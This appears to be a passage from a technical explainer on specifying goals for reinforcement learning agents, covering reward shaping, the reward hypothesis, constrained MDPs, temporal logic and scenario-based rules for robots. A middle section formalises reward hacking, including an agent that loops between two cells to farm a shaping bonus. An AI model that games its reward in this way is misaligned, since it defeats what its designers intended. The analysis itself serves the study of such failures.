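Setting off is worth about 0.71 with a penalty of 0.2 but about −4.2 with a penalty of 10, while standing still is worth zero. With the larger penalty, the detour is still the best policy, but the robot's early experience favours standing still. If it settles on that, it never finds out that one of the routes is safe. A large penalty can also obscure smaller differences that the robot needs to learn, such as the advantage of a four-step detour over a six-step one, which returns 0.59.

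### The same best policy but different learning

Shaping can also harm learning, even when it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) explains why this happens to agents that keep a table of estimated action values. Shaping affects their learning in exactly the same way as adding $\Phi(s)$ to their initial estimates for state $s$. The potential of −100 is therefore only a low initial estimate of the forbidden cell's value. The robot might avoid the cell early in training, then explore it, correct the estimate and take the shortcut. An engineer who checked the policy too early would think that the shaping had worked.

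Bad initial estimates can also slow learning. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent must find a goal, estimates that are too low can make the time to first reach it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured such effects with PPO. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line of lava with one opening. It saw only a small square of the grid, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt with no reward. The researchers compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. They also tested a naive bonus, which rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The table shows the results for a 7 × 7 view, with ten training runs per row.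 The learning score is the success rate averaged over all of training, and early deaths are the share of attempts that ended in lava during the first sixth of training.

| Added reward | Learning score | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 28.9% |
| Naive bonus | 0.00 | 7.7% |

The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths. Both potentials are negative everywhere except at the goal and in the lava, where the run ends and the potential must be zero. A step into lava therefore earns a bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus is about 0.5 with the straight-line potential, while the best ordinary step earns about 0.12. Over a whole run, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the best policy still avoids the lava. But PPO learns largely from rewards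 over short stretches of a run, and an untrained agent hasn't yet learned how much reward it loses by dying.

None of the 20 agents given the naive bonus learned to reach the goal, including ten on an easier grid with a wall instead of lava. An agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by moving between two neighbouring cells. The discounted value of doing this forever is up to about 2.0, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

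The shortest-path potential helped on the lava grid with both view sizes the researchers tested. But on the wall grid with the smaller view, 3 of 10 agents with this potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while all 10 agents without shaping learned it. The researchers suspected that a small bonus for staying far from the goal caused this. They shifted the potential to turn the bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still failed, so the cause remains unknown. The experiments covered only two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, so they show that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

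Requiring the best policy to stay unchanged can limit how much an added reward helps. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three methods with this guarantee on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. None did better than a plain bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, which has no such guarantee. Their own method, which corrects the bonus only where it would change which action is best, outperformed the plain bonus. It relies on the agent's estimates of future reward, so in practice the correction is only as good as those estimates.

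The original proof also assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews methods that change the added reward during training and finds that the guarantee holds for them only under certain conditions. Common training techniques such as rescaling rewards can also affect the guarantee.

### A requirement that no reward expresses

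The difficulty so far has been finding the right penalty, but for some requirements none exists. Abel and colleagues proved this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step.

In one example, a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and leaves each by its left or right door. Engineers want it to use the left door in one room and the right door in the other, but they don't care which room is which. Of the four deterministic policies, LR (left in the first room, right in the second) and RL are acceptable, but LL and RR are not.

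Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the total discounted reward that the robot collects in the first room if it always uses the left or the right door there, and let $b_L$ and $b_R$ be the same totals for the second room. The returns of the four policies are

$$V_{LR} = a_L + b_R, \quad V_{RL} = a_R + b_L, \quad V_{LL} = a_L + b_L, \quad V_{RR} = a_R + b_R$$

and therefore

$$V_{LR} + V_{RL} = V_{LL} + V_{RR}$$

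If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which no choice of rewards can achieve. Engineers could still reward LR alone and get an acceptable robot, but that reward would rank RL last, even though RL is equally acceptable.

Such cases also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. On an ordinary grid, where the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward can express the requirement "always move in the same direction" either.

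Adding memory to the state solves the problem with the doors. If the state includes the last door the robot used, engineers can give the robot a reward of 1 each time it uses the other door. Aurora's scenario rule requires the same kind of memory. Whether a requirement can be expressed as a reward therefore depends partly on what the engineers include in the state.

### When a reward is enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions), including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. A Markov reward can represent the goal if and only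 if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the engineers prefer one or are indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
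- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on that step but not on the histories.

The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history, while the fifth makes it possible to calculate the reward from the latest step alone. The requirement about the doors breaks the fifth axiom because after the robot has used one door, the other is better. The preference between the doors therefore reverses, but multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can only shrink it or reduce it to zero.

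An absolute ban can break the continuity axiom. Suppose a robot can take a fast trip that risks a collision or a slow trip that doesn't. According to the axiom, some small enough chance of a collision makes the two equally good. Engineers who would never accept any added risk of a collision to save time have no such break-even point, but a finite penalty always creates one. With a penalty of 100 and a 0.1% chance of a collision that doesn't delay the robot, the shortcut is worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, still more than the detour's 0.729. A larger penalty reduces the risk allowed under the best policy, but not to zero.

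Bowling and colleagues also show that a cost limit can break both independence and continuity, so no single reward can always replace it.

### When a higher score means a worse result

In practice, engineers train with a reward that only approximates what they want, known as a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving the proxy return could lower the true return. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its proxy return. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

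$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that a change from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy and true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but earns less true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no deterministic policy can score higher on the proxy than another while earning less true reward.

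This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first policy has the higher proxy return, 0.5 against 0, but the lower true return, 0.5 against 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the action probabilities are free to vary, a pair of rewards is hackable unless both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

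The proof rests on a simple property of expected return. If $\mathcal{F}^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, \mathcal{F}^\pi(s,a)$$

The return is therefore a linear function of these visit counts. If the policies are points on a map, with the proxy return rising towards the north and the true return rising towards the north-east, then a move slightly north and further west raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Such a move exists unless both returns rise in the same direction. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't rule it out, because there is still room to move in every direction.

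Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so it is never hackable in this sense, but it also can't add a requirement. A penalty that changes the ranking must exactly match the true penalty for a violation, or the pair of reward functions will be hackable.

However, a hackable pair doesn't always lead to a bad policy. Suppose the true penalty for a violation in the two-route example is 1, but the training penalty is 0.5. The shortcut then earns 0.4 in training and is truly worth −0.1, while standing still is worth 0 under both rewards. The pair is hackable because the shortcut is better than standing still under the training reward but worse under the true one. But the detour is the best policy under both rewards, so an agent that finds it does no harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, and that "hackability is far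 from a guarantee of hacking". They cite an experiment in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability by comparing the trained policy with an existing one, such as typical human driving. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward when the existing policy is in control. It is hackable if the best policy under the proxy has a lower true return than the existing policy. Suppose the existing policy takes the detour 90% of the time and the shortcut otherwise, for a true return of about 0.65. A training penalty of 0.5 passes this test, because the best policy takes the detour, with a true return of 0.729. A training penalty of 0.1 fails it, because the best policy takes the shortcut, with a true return of −0.1. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this less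 strict definition to prove that, under certain assumptions, the rewards its method produces are not hackable.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that engineers can prevent reward hacking by restricting which policies the agent may use or by limiting how far training optimises the proxy. They also recommend validating a trained policy before deployment, and list constrained reinforcement learning, the approach behind cost limits, among the alternatives to maximising a reward alone.

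## Theorems about cost limits and temporal logic

In the two-route example, engineers might accept an agent that enters the forbidden cell occasionally but not in every run. No fixed penalty can produce that behavior. With a cost limit, the engineers state how many entries they will accept, and training works out the penalty.

### The constrained decision process

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a cost signal and a limit $d$ added. The task is to find the policy with

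$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return and $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose each entry into the forbidden cell costs 1 and the limit is 0.25 expected entries per run. The shortcut returns 0.9 and costs 1, while the detour returns 0.729 and costs nothing. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability $q$ has

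$$J = 0.9q + 0.729(1-q) = 0.729 + 0.171q, \qquad J_C = q$$

The return rises with $q$, so the best policy within the limit takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and returns about 0.772. The best deterministic policy within the limit always takes the detour and returns 0.729.

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states always has a best policy that is deterministic. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that this is no longer true once there is a limit. The best action in a state can also depend on where runs start, because the limit covers all runs together. If only 40% of runs start at the fork and the others never come near the forbidden cell, the same limit allows the shortcut in 62.5% of the runs that start at the fork (0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25).

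Engineers who know the environment exactly can solve a small problem of this kind directly. Return and cost are both linear in the visit counts $\mathcal{F}^\pi(s,a)$, so finding the best counts within the limit is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In each state, the best policy takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state.

A policy that chooses at random may be hard to defend. After an accident, an investigator would want to know why the car took the risky route on that trip, and saying that it does so a quarter of the time would be a poor explanation. Engineers could insist on a deterministic policy, but deciding whether one exists that meets the limits is NP-hard, and the best one may collect much less reward.

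### A penalty that training adjusts

When the environment is large or unknown, engineers usually combine return and cost in one formula called the Lagrangian, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Imagine an opponent who chooses $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make $L$ as low as they like by raising $\lambda$. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $L = J(\pi)$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the solution to the constrained problem:

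$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. In the example,

$$L(q, \lambda) = 0.729 + 0.25\lambda + (0.171 - \lambda)\,q$$

The best $q$ is 1 if $\lambda$ is below 0.171 and 0 if it is above. At exactly 0.171, the last term vanishes and every $q$ gives the same value, about 0.772. The right multiplier thus gives the right return but makes the two routes equally good. Training with a fixed penalty of 0.171 could therefore produce a robot that always takes the shortcut, at four times the permitted cost.

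*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that many other goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state also have no equivalent fixed reward. The paper solves these problems as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward.

Lagrangian training works in this way. It alternates between improving the policy's weights $\theta$ and adjusting the penalty, with step sizes $a$ and $b$:

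$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + a\,\nabla_\theta\big[J(\pi_\theta) - \lambda J_C(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + b\,(J_C(\pi_\theta) - d)\big)$$

The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

Suppose $b = 0.05$ and the robot switches fully to the best route for the current penalty after every update. The penalty starts at zero, so the robot takes the shortcut, and each update adds 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. After five updates the penalty is 0.1875 and the robot switches to the detour. Each update now subtracts 0.0125, so after two more the penalty is 0.1625 and the robot returns to the shortcut. It then repeats a cycle of one shortcut and three detours.

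The robot meets the limit exactly on average over the cycle. But no single policy in the cycle is the best one, and engineers who stop training at the wrong moment get a robot that enters the forbidden cell in every run. They could save all four policies and pick one at random for each run.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* recommends changing the policy slowly and the penalty quickly. In a simulation with one choice between two actions, this led to the correct probability, although the values oscillated and converged slowly. With the speeds reversed, the policy kept swinging between the two extremes. According to the post, nearly all papers that used two speeds had them reversed. Its author had not seen a complete proof that the recommended version works.

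### Limits that apply to every step

The best policy in the example meets its limit but still breaks the rule in a quarter of runs. A limit of zero would rule out the shortcut, but if every route carries even a small risk, no policy can meet that limit.

A limit on the total also treats ten light scrapes as equal to one crash if their costs add up to the same number. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the cost of each step:

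$$C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{for every step } t$$

A separate constraint for every step would be slow to compute, so they limit the worst step of the run. The program keeps the highest cost so far, $M_t$, and records only increases:

$$D_t = \max(C_t - M_t,\ 0)$$

If the costs in a run are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the highest cost so far, $M_t$, increases by 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. These increases add up to 0.9, the highest cost in the run. This expresses the highest cost as a sum over steps, which training methods can handle. The state has to include $M_t$ because each increase depends on it.

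Limiting the expected worst cost isn't enough, however. In the two-route example, the worst cost is 1 in a quarter of runs and 0 in the rest, so its average is still 0.25. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit the mean $E$ of the worst cost plus a multiple of its variance $V$:

$$E + kV \le w$$

For the mixed policy, $E = q$ and $V = q(1-q)$. With $k = 10$ and $w = 0.25$, the robot may take the shortcut in at most about 2.3% of runs, compared with 25% before. The worst cost of a run stays within $E + kV$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(1 + k^2 V)$. Here that lower bound is 69%, while the true probability is 97.7%. The bound is loose because it has to hold for any distribution of costs. A larger $k$ makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.

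Zhao and colleagues consider a strict guarantee for every step impractical if the algorithm has no model of the environment, because a random disturbance could be any size. Methods with stronger guarantees need some prior knowledge, such as a bound on how much the outcome can change when the action changes slightly.

### Linear temporal logic

Costs describe single steps, but many requirements concern the order of events. Linear temporal logic is a language for writing such requirements precisely. A formula is either true or false of a whole run, which the logic treats as infinite. It combines simple statements such as "door" (the robot is at the door) with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and operators for time:

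- $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$, "always": $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step.
- $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$, "eventually": $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$, "until": $\psi$ becomes true at some point, and $\varphi$ is true at every step before that.
- $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$, "next": $\varphi$ is true at the next step.

The first two operators can be defined using "until". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ as "true until $\varphi$" and $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ as meaning that $\neg\varphi$ never happens. Operators can also be nested. For a pendulum that has to swing up and stay up, the formula is $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\text{up}$.

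Suppose a robot must fetch a key, then reach a door, and never touch a wet floor:

$$\mathsf{F}(\text{key} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{door}) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{wet}$$

This formula lets the robot pass the door on its way to the key. Engineers who want to forbid that can add $\neg\text{door}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{key}$. The English sentence doesn't specify whether this is allowed, so they have to decide when they write the formula. The agent is then trained to maximise the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

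### From a formula to a reward

Like the requirement about the two doors, this one needs a state with memory, in this case of whether the robot has fetched the key. To add it, engineers convert the formula into an automaton, a small machine that is always in one of a few states and changes state according to what happens at each step. For the key and the door, it needs four:

| Current state | At the key | At the door | On the wet floor | Elsewhere |
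|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Has key | No key | Failed | No key |
| Has key | Has key | Done | Failed | Has key |
| Done | Done | Done | Failed | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A run satisfies the formula if the automaton reaches "Done" and stays there. If runs end as soon as the robot reaches the door with the key, the automaton only has to reach "Done".

Engineers then combine the automaton's state with the robot's. With 100 grid cells and 4 automaton states, there are 400 combined states. In a corridor between the key and the door, the robot can now learn to go toward the key in the state "No key" and toward the door in "Has key". A reward of 1 for the change from "Has key" to "Done" depends only on the current combined state and the next one, so ordinary training algorithms can use it.

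*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the usual approach in the field. Engineers don't need to know any probabilities to use it, because a program can update the automaton while the simulator runs. The same kind of automaton can form part of a shield.

A reward machine is an automaton of this kind with a reward attached to each transition. Engineers could add a reward of 0.1 for the change from "No key" to "Has key" to encourage the robot early in training. The robot can't collect this reward repeatedly, because the machine never returns to "No key". The reward could still change which policy is best, for example if the key is easy to reach but the way to the door is risky.

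*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives an example in which memory is necessary even if engineers know all the probabilities. A car must visit a petrol station exactly once and then drive on forever, and its score is its average reward per step. One visit has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps, so a car that refuels once scores the same as one that never refuels. A reward machine can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one. The paper proves that a suitable machine with average rewards exists for every formula of linear temporal logic.

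Most training algorithms use discounted rewards instead, and these can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the robot already has the key and can take one of two routes to the door. The fast route takes two steps, with a 10% chance that the robot slips onto the wet floor. The dry route takes four steps and is certain to satisfy the formula. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the fast route but only 0.729 for the dry one. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 corrects this, with returns of 0.891 and 0.970. But if the dry route took 20 steps, its return would be 0.826 even with the higher $\gamma$, and the robot would again choose the fast route.

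Alur and colleagues proved that no choice of discounted rewards avoids this problem for all transition probabilities, even with a reward machine. Some methods work if the discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which engineers usually don't know.

### Why no number of samples is enough

Even with the right objective, engineers want to know how long to train. The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An algorithm meets it if, for any error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there is a limit on the number of samples it needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1 - \delta$. That limit may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the algorithm isn't given them.

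Algorithms for discounted rewards can meet this standard. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a temporal-logic formula is learnable in this sense only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. "The robot stays dry for the next two steps" meets this condition, but "always stay dry" and "eventually reach the door" don't.

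The reason is that the outcome can depend entirely on a very rare transition. For example, a robot might face a jammed door with two buttons. In one building, each press of the left button opens the door with probability $p$, each press of the right button opens a trapdoor with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. In another building, the buttons are swapped. A robot that keeps pressing the correct button is certain to get through eventually, while one that keeps pressing the wrong button never does.

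After $N$ presses, the probability that nothing has happened yet is $(1-p)^N$. In that case the two buildings look identical, and the robot can only guess. To be right with probability at least $1 - \delta$ in both buildings, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For 90% confidence, this is 1,609 presses if $p$ is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ could be smaller still, no number of presses is enough for every building. The same reasoning applies to "never fall through the trapdoor". Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety properties in general have this problem.

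Discounting removes it by making late events unimportant. With a reward of 1 for getting through the door, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.001$, the correct button has an expected return of only about 0.01, so a wrong guess loses almost nothing. Without discounting, a wrong guess reduces the expected return from 1 to 0.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms in this environment with values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001. As $p$ fell, the algorithms needed more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy.

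The theorem covers every learning algorithm, including those that train neural networks, but it rules out only a guarantee that holds for all environments at once. If engineers know that every relevant event in their building has a probability of at least one in a hundred, they can calculate how many samples they need.

### Guarantees under weaker demands

The simplest solution is to set a deadline, such as reaching the door within 200 steps without touching the wet floor. Yang and colleagues proved that every formula with a fixed horizon is learnable. With a deadline, any event too rare to appear in training has little effect. For example, if a slip has a one-in-a-million chance of happening at each step, ignoring it changes the chance of success over 200 steps by at most about 0.02 percentage points. However, the formula does not cover what happens after step 200, and a robot that arrives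 at step 201 counts as a failure. The state must also include the time, which could turn 400 combined states into 80,000.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that discounted reward machines are learnable, for a similar reason. If no reward is larger than 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the rewards after the first 917 steps add less than 0.01 to the return. But the guarantee is for the discounted return, and the policy that maximises that return may be the one that risks the wet floor.

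*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) keeps the original formula but requires one more number from engineers, the recurrence time $T$. Every run in a finite environment eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. $T$ is the number of steps a run needs to visit every state in such a group twice with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, whichever deterministic policy the robot follows. Once it has done so, its long-term behaviour is clear. In the building with the two buttons, $T$ grows as $p$ shrinks.

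Their algorithm builds a model of the environment:

1. Assume that every action the robot has tried fewer than $k$ times in a state leads to certain success.
2. Calculate the best policy for this optimistic model, and run it for $T$ steps.
3. Once the robot has tried an action $k$ times in a state, replace the optimistic assumption with the observed frequencies.
4. Repeat until the robot has tried every action $k$ times in every state that the policy can reach within $T$ steps.

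The optimism makes the robot explore where it has the least data. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the final policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples grows only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $T$ and the size of the problem.

Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where the robot had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The combined process had 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, their formula for $k$ requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state. Training took around 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal, although the theorem guaranteed only a result within 30 percentage points of the best. They suspect far fewer tries would be enough.

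The harder problem is knowing $T$. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound for engineers who know only the smallest transition probability, but for this grid, where that probability is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps. If engineers guess too low a value for $T$, the guarantee no longer holds, and the algorithm may stop before it encounters an important transition.

Another option is to drop the fixed number of samples and require only that the policy become optimal in the long run. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) does this for the task of reaching a target, to which all temporal-logic formulas can be reduced. At stage $i$, its algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least $1/2^i$ and aims for an error of at most $1/2^i$ with a failure probability of at most $1/2^i$.

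If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.001, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards. If the second-best policy is worse than the best by 0.0001, then from stage 14 onwards the permitted error is smaller than that gap, so every stage that succeeds finds an optimal policy. The failure probabilities of all stages from the 14th onwards add up to about 0.012%. With probability 1, only finitely many stages fail, so every policy from some stage onwards is optimal.

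Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, reach a similar guarantee without a model of the environment. Their algorithm stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the probability of reaching the target, fixed at 1 for target states and 0 for failed ones. After each step to a new state $s'$, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the best estimate there, with step size $\alpha$ and no discounting:

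$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The key-and-door task has 400 combined states and four actions, so this takes 1,600 estimates and 1,600 visit counts, while a full model could need 640,000 transition probabilities. On standard benchmarks, the faster of two versions found the optimal values with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

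The proof assumes that the agent can't stay forever in any group of states before the run ends. A robot that can move back and forth between two dry cells violates this assumption. Engineers would first have to merge such cells into a single state, which requires knowing which moves are possible.

Engineers can't tell when either algorithm's policy has become optimal, because that depends on probabilities they don't know. Both algorithms also store values for each state separately, so the guarantees don't apply to neural networks like the Turtlebot's.

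## Training experiments with engineers' rules

Neural networks have no such guarantees, so engineers have to test whether a network trained with a rule follows it. Starting in 2022, researchers in Israel and Italy ran such tests on Aurora and the Turtlebot, writing the requirements as scenario rules.

### Rules as small programs

Scenario-based programming builds a program from small independent parts called scenarios, each of which usually covers one requirement. At each step, every scenario declares which events it requests, which it waits for and which it blocks. A selection mechanism then picks an event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks. The scenarios that requested or waited for that event move on to their next declaration, and the others keep their current one.

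*Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that mixes water. One scenario requests three portions of hot water, one at a time, and another does the same for cold water. The six portions can come in any of 20 orders. If engineers later decide that two hot portions must never come in a row, they add a third scenario without changing the first two. The new scenario waits for a hot portion and then blocks hot water until something else has happened, which leaves four possible orders.

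Rules that are sensible individually can still leave the program stuck when combined. If the selection mechanism picks cold, cold, hot, cold, hot, only a request for hot water remains. The new scenario blocks it, so the program stops one portion short. A model checker can find such dead ends in advance because each scenario has only a few states. Yaacov and colleagues built one that explores each scenario separately and then combines the results.

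### A penalty for the third increase

In their Aurora experiment, Yerushalmi and colleagues ran a single scenario alongside the training. It waits for each of the agent's three actions (increase, decrease or keep the sending rate) and blocks "increase" after two increases in a row, until the agent does something else. During training, the simulator still carries out a blocked action, but the agent receives a worse reward.

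If $\tilde{R}_t$ is the simulator's ordinary reward, the reward for a blocked action is

$$R_t = \alpha \tilde{R}_t - \Delta, \quad \text{with } \Delta \ge 0$$

and all other rewards stay the same. The researchers set $\alpha = 0$, so a blocked action earned only the penalty, however much it raised throughput. They report the other setting as $\Delta = -4.5$. Taken literally, the formula would turn this into a bonus of 4.5 for every violation. Since violations became rarer, −4.5 was almost certainly the reward itself. A short run then looks like this:

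| Step | Action | Increases in a row before it | Blocked? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Increase | 0 | No | Ordinary |
| 2 | Increase | 1 | No | Ordinary |
| 3 | Increase | 2 | Yes | −4.5 |
| 4 | Increase | 3 | Yes | −4.5 |
| 5 | Keep | 4 | No | Ordinary |
| 6 | Increase | 0 | No | Ordinary |

Yerushalmi and colleagues found the penalty by trial and error. Penalties below 2 did not make the agent follow the rule, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted its learning of the main task. The same two failures appeared in the two-route example.

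An agent trained without the rule broke it 35 to 45 times per 400-step episode, or in 9–11% of steps. The agent trained with the rule broke it once or twice per episode, or in about 0.34% of steps, and reached a similar reward. It needed about 40,000 training epochs, compared with about 3,000 for the agent trained without the rule.

The researchers call this a work in progress. It compares one agent of each kind on one rule and counts violations during training. A thirtyfold drop is unlikely to be luck, but other random seeds could give a noticeably different figure. The remaining rate of 0.34% of steps still means more than one violation in an average episode.

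The rule was meant to leave bandwidth for other senders, but the experiment didn't measure how much they got. An agent could obey the rule and still crowd them out by raising its rate twice, holding it for one step and raising it twice again.

### Blocked actions as costs

Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, avoided the search for a penalty by using a cost limit. They trained Turtlebot policies with the same nine inputs and three actions as before but with 32 units in each hidden layer, which makes 1,475 parameters. Robots that usually reached their targets still wasted time on the way, so the researchers wrote three rules:

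- After a turn in one direction, the robot must not turn in the other direction until it has moved forward.
- The robot must not turn more than 180° in one direction, because a turn the other way would be shorter.
- If the target is straight ahead and the path is clear, the robot must not turn.

Whenever the robot takes an action that rule $k$ blocks, the cost $c_k$ for that step is 1, and each rule has its own limit.

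Ordinary Lagrangian training worked badly here. The multipliers rose quickly early on, so training concentrated on avoiding costs, and the robots did not reach a high success rate. Corsi and colleagues therefore gave the return a weight $\alpha$ of its own and maximised

$$\alpha J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k J_{C_k}(\pi), \quad \text{with } \alpha + \sum_k \lambda_k = 1 \text{ and } \sum_k \lambda_k \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

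so that the return always has at least half of the total weight. If the raw multipliers for the three rules are 1, 2 and 5, the program divides each by twice their sum, which gives 1/16, 1/8 and 5/16, and $\alpha$ is 1/2.

The multipliers also started at zero and stayed there until the robot had succeeded in more than 60% of the last 100 runs. After that, their learning rate was a tenth of the policy's. This reverses the advice to change the policy slowly and the penalty quickly, but the success rate still levelled off at a high value.

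Capping the multipliers limits how strongly this method can enforce a rule. Dividing the formula by $\alpha$ shows that a violation of rule $k$ reduces the robot's return by $\lambda_k/\alpha$, and these penalties can never add up to more than 1. Unlike the penalty in ordinary Lagrangian training, they cannot keep rising past that limit, so the policy will go on breaking a rule that needs a larger penalty. The robot that might slip into the forbidden cell needed a penalty above 17.1, which this method could not reach.

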